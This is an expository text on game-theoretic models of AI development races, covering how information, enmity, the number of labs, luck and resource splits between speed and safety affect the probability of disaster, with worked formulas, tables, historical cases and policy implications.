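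The cut raises the team's score by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/µ. In that case its payoff rises from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore εes/µ.

The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous if the team would have won anyway. The chance of that is 1/n, and the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

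In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, so the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. Neither team gains from cutting safety, because both cut it equally and each still wins half the time. Each expects a payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. But if one team chose complete safety, the other would gain by cutting its own.

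### When teams know more

Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team weighs the same benefit and loss as before, but it now knows how likely it is to win. With two teams, a team of capability x beats its rival with probability x/µ, so the expected loss from a cut in safety is εx/µ.

The benefit is slightly harder to find, because safety now varies with capability. A more capable rival also takes more precautions, so scores rise more slowly than capability does. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of ε lets a team overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Setting benefit equal to cost gives

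es/(1 − s′) = x

and the solution is s = x/(1 + e). For n teams it becomes

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. A capable team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a risky win. A weak team rarely wins, so extra risk costs it little. The most capable team always wins, which means that serious danger arises only when every team is weak. Writing K for en − e + 1, the overall risk of disaster is

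1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is below K

Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is K or more

Under public information, every team knows every capability. The most capable team, the leader, still wins, but its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. It would then get slightly less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

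s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is e or more

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

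| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 0.75, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 43% | 42% |
| e = 0.75, µ = 3 | 0% | 11% | 23% |

With e = 1, each increase in knowledge raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the spread of accurate information causes harm. The gap between private and public information widens as µ grows from 1.5 to 3. With private information, a race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of µ. With public information, the teams need only be close together, and the chance of that falls roughly in proportion to µ.

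### How much the loser loses

Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.75 removes the risk entirely in the no-information case at µ = 1.5, because en is then also 1.5. When losing is a quarter less bad, neither team gains by reducing safety. The same change has much less effect when teams know their capabilities, but it reverses the order of the other two cases, making public information slightly safer than private information until µ passes about 1.57. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception for races in which both µ and e are low.

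Enmity, e, can be high even between rivals that bear each other no ill will. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two sources of it. One is an existing rivalry. The United States took risks to beat Germany to the atomic bomb that it presumably would not have taken to beat Britain. The other is the size of the advantage the technology brings. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

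Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. In general, e is the difference in value between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a disaster −9, then e is 0.1. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the risk of disaster is then 0% with no information, 18% with private information and 7% with public information. The high risks at e = 1 therefore apply to teams for which a shared disaster is no worse than losing. That might describe a company that thinks only about its own survival, but it is less plausible for a government that takes the possibility of human extinction seriously.

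Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the winner's advantage and the harm from a catastrophe as separate quantities. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm would be great enough, both pause out of self-interest. If it would be smaller, under some conditions the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

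An agreement could also reduce enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a promise by every firm to donate a share τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. If firms value those donations as much as winning the money themselves, enmity falls from e to (1 − τ)e. A 25% pledge would then lower e from 1 to 0.75, which is enough to remove the risk in the no-information example. If firms see the donated money as 40% as bad as a disaster, the required pledge rises to about 36%. This assumes that the winner would pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a prize might be powerful enough to break its promise.

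Rivals can also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that even a state that greatly fears disasters chooses less safety when its rival fears them less, because it responds to the rival's cuts to safety.

### More teams

With no information, adding teams always raises the risk until it reaches its maximum, except when µ is so large that every team stays completely safe. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 25% to 70%. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. With public information, the risk in the same example rises from 52% to 75%. The average gap between the two best teams is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams tends to shrink the leader's lead and leave it less room for precautions.

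Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 3, the risk is 17% with five teams and 8% with two. At µ = 5, it is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Five teams become safer than two at about µ = 3.8. Adding teams makes each one less careful, but it also makes the best team less likely to be weak, and only weak teams take risks. The second effect is stronger when µ is large.

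Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, but their formulas represent a merger only as one fewer team. Two merged laboratories would presumably be more capable than either was alone. The effect on risk would depend on whether this widened their lead over the rest or, if they had been trailing, brought them closer to the leader.

### Does it help to know how far behind you are?

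In this model, public information is dangerous only when it reveals a close race, because a leader whose lead is at least e chooses complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 3, the lead is that large in 44% of races. The 30% average risk comes entirely from the other 56%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues examine when the good side prevails. Their model has two states and keeps most of the earlier assumptions, including the range of capabilities and the score, which they call performance. But the higher score no longer wins for certain. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

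exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one.

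Luck makes a close race much less dangerous. Suppose both states know that they are exactly level. In the earlier model, the leader's safety is Δ/e, so here it is zero and disaster is certain. With luck, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4. Multiplying this by the gain es, and setting it equal to the cost ε/2, gives

s = 2/(me)

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, both states choose complete safety if m is 2, a safety of 0.44 if m is 5 and a safety of 0.22 if m is 10.

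Luck also makes private information more dangerous relative to public information. A weak state that cannot see its rival's capability cuts corners in the hope that the rival is weak too. If the higher score always wins, the stronger state wins and the weak state's recklessness harms nobody. When luck affects the outcome, the weak state sometimes wins, and its recklessness can then do harm. If capabilities were public, the weak state would know that it was too far behind for cutting corners to improve its chances much, and it would take more precautions.

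Emery-Xu and colleagues computed the risk for e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. Private information is the most dangerous case when m is below about 6, and public information is when m is above 6. The difference nearly disappears again when luck plays no part, since the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give about 49% for both cases at these values of e and µ. High decisiveness alone does not make public information more dangerous. In the earlier example with e = 0.75 and µ = 1.5, the higher score always wins, yet public information is slightly safer.

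Emery-Xu and colleagues prove part of the original claim, that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. This result has limited practical use, because a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own capability. Governments and companies mostly face a choice between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on enmity, the range of capabilities and luck.

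Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Secrecy also has effects that a model with a single choice of safety cannot represent. It kept followers competing in the patent race with delayed observation, and in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back.

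### What happened in past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

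In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would accept that it was behind. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the country responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. Proof might also have alarmed the Americans even more.

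The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, a close second in the space race, launched its own satellite four months later. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American programme a low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil could have built them but stayed out of a race in which they would have been visibly far behind.

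These cases fit the model loosely. There is only one case for each combination. The treaty comes with technology transfers and the threat of retaliation, either of which could explain restraint. The missile and space cases show states speeding up, which does not mean they took fewer precautions.

The atomic bomb project gives better evidence on safety itself. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. It later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller and others still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. This is what one would expect if rising decisiveness lowers safety. But the United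 States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen too.

### Followers in an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues report simulations but no experiment with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment with 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units.

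Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback. If a player who won or tied had a setback, they lost all their earnings from the task. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The setback did not affect the rival's earnings, so the experiment did not include a disaster that hurt both players.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but they found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded mainly to their rival. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

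Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is fragile, because it narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and failed it in another (p = 0.113). The effect of a lead was also different for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

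This result is better evidence about narrow gaps than about wide ones. Everyone in the experiment started level, and a gap could grow by at most half a step per round, so few players can have been so far behind that catching up was hopeless. The models also predict danger when gaps are narrow, so the result need not contradict the idea that a follower who knows it is behind will be more careful. It does weaken any hope that a small, visible lead will make a race safer.

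### When developers choose what to reveal

All three information cases treat knowledge as fixed, but AI companies decide much of what their rivals learn. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its own system. Publishing the evidence helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

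In Ding's model, a warning can prompt the rival to speed up if the rival thinks it can still catch up. An advanced laboratory loses more from this than a less advanced one, so it warns less often. The rival knows this and infers less progress from each warning than it otherwise would. If the lead were too large to close, a warning would instead discourage the rival, which matches the calming effect of a wide gap in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

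Paying laboratories to publish warnings can make a rival speed up more often. Suppose that 60% of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that a given laboratory is advanced is at least 40%. When the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. If the benefit of publishing is 2.3 units, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Raising the benefit to 3.45 units produces 50% more warnings, but the rival now speeds up after 75% of them, so it speeds up more than twice as often overall.

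Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of a shared accident if reducing that risk is a laboratory's only reason to publish. Such a laboratory will publish only when the defensive benefit outweighs the danger of a faster rival. Outside rewards remove this guarantee, because a laboratory may then publish for the money.

### Whose safety matters

Armstrong and colleagues consider only the winner's level of safety. This is reasonable if the first powerful AI determines the outcome and weaker systems are harmless, but less so if a losing team's tests could also cause a disaster. A laboratory could release a pathogen by accident, for example, even if it would never produce a useful biological weapon.

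Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. With two states, no information and no luck, the equilibrium becomes

s = µ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e))/(2e)

again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risk of disaster rises from 25% when only the winner matters to 62.5% when both matter equally. With e = 0.75, it rises from 0% to 37.5%. Each state still pays for its precautions with its own speed, but now they do less to protect its prize if it wins, because part of the danger comes from the rival. The state therefore takes fewer of them. Simulations of the public-information case, with m at 5 and at 10, also show more danger as the loser's share grows.

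The original formulas assume that only the winner matters, so they understate the danger if several AI developers can each cause a catastrophe before or after the race ends.

### Does safety always cost speed?

The other important assumption is that each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar assumption, calling the lost speed an "alignment tax". In a working version of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues call it restrictive to assume that safety reduces performance at a constant rate and that its effects are known. They add that uncertainty about these effects may lead a cautious state to invest less in safety.

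Some precautions can help a developer compete. Customers may refuse to buy an AI system that leaks data or ignores instructions, for example. A team in the model would always take a precaution that raised its score, so the formulas apply only to precautions that slow a team down overall. The danger depends on how many of the measures that prevent disasters do this.

If a unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, the effect in the model is the same as doubling µ. In the example with e = 1, raising µ from 1.5 to 3 lowers the risk from 25% to zero with no information, and from 52% to 30% with public information. In the model, research that lets teams add safety with less loss of score never increases the risk.

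Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of a related model with Robert Trager, gives a less hopeful account. In that model, a company can use a safety breakthrough to build a more powerful system at the same risk as before, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. Small improvements help reliably only if companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they then can't trade extra safety for more performance. The two accounts differ on whether a developer that has cut its precautions to the minimum could still gain performance by taking on more risk. In other models, including the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), developers divide a budget between speed and safety.

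In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team can also choose complete safety at any moment if it accepts a lower score, which assumes that somebody already knows how to make the system safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing shortens the time researchers have to study AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. A leader far enough ahead to choose s = 1 might then find that the necessary methods do not exist, partly because it and its rivals moved so fast.

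## Dividing resources between speed and safety before the finish

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that drops its precautions improves its score but does not make the race end sooner. Real development takes months or years, during which companies repeatedly decide how much money, staff and computing power to spend on speed. Those decisions affect both when the race ends and how dangerous the winning system is.

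### A race in a set number of steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps between two players. A player that follows safety procedures takes one step per round and pays a cost c. A player that ignores them pays nothing and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In every round the players also share a benefit b from the AI products they already sell, and the faster player gets the larger part. The first to finish wins the prize B, or they split it if they finish together.

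A player that always ignores safety has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A regulator may also catch the player in any round, in which case the player loses that round's benefit but can still win the prize.

The table shows average payoffs per round for one set of values that Han and colleagues use: b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, a 60% risk of a setback and a 10% chance of detection in each round.

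| Rival's behaviour | Safe, 100 steps | Unsafe, 100 steps | Safe, 100,000 steps | Unsafe, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 60.9 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Always unsafe | 0.84 | 30.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

In the short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the sales, and a player does better by ignoring safety whatever its rival does. Both players therefore ignore safety and earn 30.8, when they could have earned 51 if both had stayed safe. In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to earnings per round, and ignoring safety mainly puts a steady income at risk. A player earns more by staying safe, though only slightly more if its rival is unsafe.

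Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who, rather than calculating all this, tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start safe and then copy their rival's last move. With a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe players take over when races are short, and safe and conditional players take over when races are long.

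W is the length of the whole race, and each player keeps the same strategy from start to finish. The model therefore compares short races with long ones. It does not represent a careful developer abandoning its precautions as it nears the finish.

### When rules would help

In a short race the sales hardly matter, so the important comparisons involve only the prize. Two safe players average B/2W each per round. Two unsafe players average sB/2W, because they finish sooner, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for the pair when

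p > 1 − 1/s

Which behaviour spreads is a separate matter. A safe player earns B/2W against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player earns (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. If players meet both kinds of rival equally often, safety does better when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that safe development spreads without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, the players would all be better off developing safely but drift into unsafe development, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, they argue that regulation would do harm, because the players earn more by taking the risk.

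The 33% threshold depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe players win the same prize as two safe ones in fewer rounds, and averaging counts this as a gain, as if another equally valuable race were about to start. If the players care about their total earnings from a single race, the pair earns more in a short race when both are safe, however small the risk of a setback. Safety would then spread only when the risk exceeds 67%, so rules would help at any risk up to that level. Total earnings seem the better measure for AGI if it can arrive only once, although players who discount the future would still put some value on finishing early. Both measures count only the developers' earnings and not the harm to everyone else.

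More teams make the conflict worse. With N teams the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(N·Hs)

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams and s = 1.5, it is 94%. A single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

Han and colleagues also tested a version in which an unsafe player's setback destroys its safe rival's earnings. This did not change the thresholds in short races, because a safe player facing an unsafe rival would lose the prize anyway and so had almost no earnings to destroy.

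### The opposite advice for a long race

In a long race, only the regular income matters. With the same values for b and c and no detection, two safe players earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each before allowing for setbacks. Ignoring safety is therefore better for the pair if the risk of a setback is below 50%. But conditional players can take over from unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, so between 25% and 50% the population may become more cautious than is good for its earnings. Han and colleagues suggest that a government should encourage risk-taking in this range, for example by monitoring less.

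This advice depends on an assumption that favours conditional players. Against an unsafe rival, they behave unsafely from the second round on, but the payoff formula includes no risk of a setback for them. If they bore the same risk as their rival, they would take over only above 50%, and the conflict would disappear. The same happens in the version where a disaster hits both players in full. The contrast between short and long races is more dependable, because it requires only that the prize be large compared with the income earned along the way.

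### More firms, less safety

Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas Han and colleagues' players are either wholly safe or wholly unsafe. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

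A much simpler model than theirs illustrates the mechanism. Suppose N firms have equal budgets and each spends a share x on speed. A firm's chance of arriving first is proportional to its x, and x is also the probability that its AGI causes a disaster. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if a rival does, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Nobody discounts the future. If all firms choose the same x, each expects

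(1 − x)/N − x

and in equilibrium

x = (N − 1)/(3N − 1)

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Expected payoff of each firm | Expected payoff of a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

As more firms join the race, each becomes less likely to win, so it has less reason to protect the value of its own win. It also has more rivals it could beat to the prize by speeding up.

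With more than three firms, every firm in the example expects to lose from the race, yet none wants to leave. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer if another firm caused a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number in their fuller model, above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that firms keep going "because other firms are racing".

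This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slowed everyone would remove the pressure to cut safety. But a company might behave the same way if it underestimated the danger or wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors, so public warnings alone do not show that an industry has passed the critical number.

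More competitors do not always make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, had earlier modelled a contest in which additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity however much they value winning, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues also found some cases, under private information, where more teams lowered the risk. The fact that AI developers are racing toward a shared danger is therefore not enough to justify limiting their number.

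### When more resources make a race safer

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, the extra resources can also make a disaster less likely, because firms spend part of them on safety, but above that number they make a disaster more likely.

Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI, could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety. A government project that put safety first could also help, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. Both ideas require a government to judge whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, which depends on how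 much firms expect to lose in a disaster.

### Progress and danger on a scale from 0 to 1

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, follows capability and danger month by month. Capability F starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and reaches the finish line at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has computing power K, which doubles every six months. It spends a share x on capability research and a share s on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Progress follows the equation

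dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

The left-hand side is the speed of progress. φ(F) rises with capability because better AI helps with research. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start. The exponent ε is 1/2, so a lab must quadruple its research computing to double its speed.

The hazard rate of a disaster, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

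The first term in brackets, h(F), is the danger of having a system of capability F in use for a month. The second, which grows with the speed of progress, is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. At the rate Gan assumes, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

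Slowing down lets a lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also adds risk by keeping the lab at that level for more months. If labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower race would be more dangerous.

Computing power has three uses in the model, but the racing labs do not choose how much goes to safety research. Gan fixes that share at 5%, so a lab that slows down moves computing power to customers instead. Slowing down makes the race safer by giving safety researchers more time, not more computing power. Gan has to fix the share because income from customers does not count in the labs' payoffs, so a lab free to choose would move all of its customers' computing power into safety.

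### Two reasons for excess speed

Labs race in this model partly because arriving earlier improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive a lead is. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. The contest is milder than a race in which arriving first guarantees everything, because a lead only improves the odds and the prize is only half of what the labs stand to gain. Each lab keeps its share of the other half whoever wins, provided there is no disaster.

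The other reason is that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. A disaster at one of three labs destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

Let V be the amount by which total hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer to finish. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would slow them until V fell to r, the monthly discount rate. The prize would not affect the speed this rule sets, because some lab will win it at any common speed.

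A lab deciding alone controls only one Nth of the hazard, so its extra month removes V/N. Waiting costs it r, plus κ(N − 1)π/N in worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. Multiplying everything by N shows that the lab accepts another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3%, or 33 times the 0.25% required under the common rule.

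The table gives the results. In the "no contest" row, a lottery assigns the prize regardless of speed. In the row below it, the labs still compete, but each takes into account all the danger its own research adds.

| Case | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of race | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
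| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every lab also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of disaster under a common rule would fall further, to 4.1%.

The common rule nearly stops capability research at first. Labs still finish because their total computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even 0.06% of it eventually becomes a substantial amount. Most of the benefit comes from this very long delay. A rule that allowed only one extra year would leave a nearly 50% chance of disaster. The rule is best only for the labs as a group, because the calculation leaves out the customers who would wait for better AI and the people outside the labs whom a disaster would harm.

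### How much the contest explains

Gan removes the contest from the model and recalculates the race to find how much of the excess danger comes from the contest. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop that a common rule would achieve. But if each lab first counts all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total drop.

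The order in which we remove the two causes matters because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including better odds in the contest, three times the weight it would otherwise have. Removing either cause therefore shrinks the effect of the other, so the average of the two orders is a fairer summary than either one. The assumed danger also affects the result, and Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25% probability of disaster.

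| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, competition is on average the smaller cause of the problem, so a policy that only reduced the rewards for finishing first would leave more of the problem in place.

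These percentages are not independent evidence about the AI industry, because Gan assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and chose κ so that the model would produce that result. Impatience and the uncounted danger could not account for such a high share, so the contest had to account for the rest. The calculation shows how much a contest would have to contribute if labs raced that fast.

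### Inputs from a scenario

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are not estimates of how long any company's race will take or how dangerous its systems are. The 25% comes from another group's forecast of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

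The model cannot reproduce its assumed racing speed at every level of danger. If the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted danger alone push labs past 50%, even without a contest. The fit also fails if the full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter race concentrates the same danger into fewer months, so each month at a given capability is more dangerous and labs have another reason to hurry.

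Keeping κ at 0.075 avoids the second problem. If the race would take 9 months at Gan's original speed, labs then put 95% of their resources, the most they can, into capability research, and the risk is 77%. If it would take 36 months, they put in 33% and the risk is 66%. In both cases a common rule lowers the risk below 10%. The advantage of a common rule is therefore less sensitive to the length of the race than the exact share due to the contest is.

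All these results rely on two simplifications. First, danger stops when capability reaches 1, on the assumption that AI still under human control can then help make its successors safe. Second, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so it cannot ease off after gaining a lead or give up after falling behind. Gan acknowledges that visible leads could change the speed of the race, as they do in patent races.

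Adding labs also speeds up the race in Gan's model, but for a different reason than in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Each of Gan's labs has its own computing power, so a new lab takes nothing from the others. Going from two labs to four raises the share of resources they devote to capability research from 11% to 95%, and the risk of disaster from 53% to 81%. These figures assume that, when all labs move at the same speed, their number does not affect the total danger. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs.

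### Publishing every finding

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would advance together, and none could improve its odds by working faster. The danger would come from one shared body of knowledge that every lab's research added to, so each lab would weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Both reasons for excess speed would disappear, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule even if no one imposed that rule.

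Sharing had nearly the opposite effect in Grossman and Shapiro's patent race. A firm that licensed its halfway result let its rival catch up, and the two then competed harder than before. The effect differed because the final discovery stayed private, so there was still a reward for speed. Partial openness in AI could work similarly. A lab that published its results six months late would keep a six-month lead, and keeping some research unpublished would restore part of the reward for speed.

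Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever the labs published. The disaster in the model comes from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, so the model does not cover someone using a published finding to build a weapon. A reader who worries mainly about misuse could therefore accept Gan's mathematics and still oppose open publication.

### When one lab slows down

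If only one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. A more modest cut to 10% by one lab does only slightly better by this measure, achieving 30% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, at least about credible commitments to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that competitors in their model should respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. One lab's restraint improves its rivals' odds of winning. If the prize is large, the rivals slow down, because their expected payoff is now so high that raising it further matters less to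 them. If the prize is small, they speed up, because a lab that had a one-in-three chance is now closer to even odds, where extra speed changes the outcome most.

The threshold is a prize worth N(N − 2) times the amount each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. For three labs the multiple is 3, the value Gan uses, so rivals do not react to a very small cut. For four labs it is 8. Restraint by one company is therefore more likely to provoke its rivals when there are more labs, unless the prize is very large.

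A joint promise to slow down would not last in this model without enforcement. At the pace set by the common rule, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% reduction a lab requires before it will wait. So each lab would gain by breaking the promise while the others kept it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

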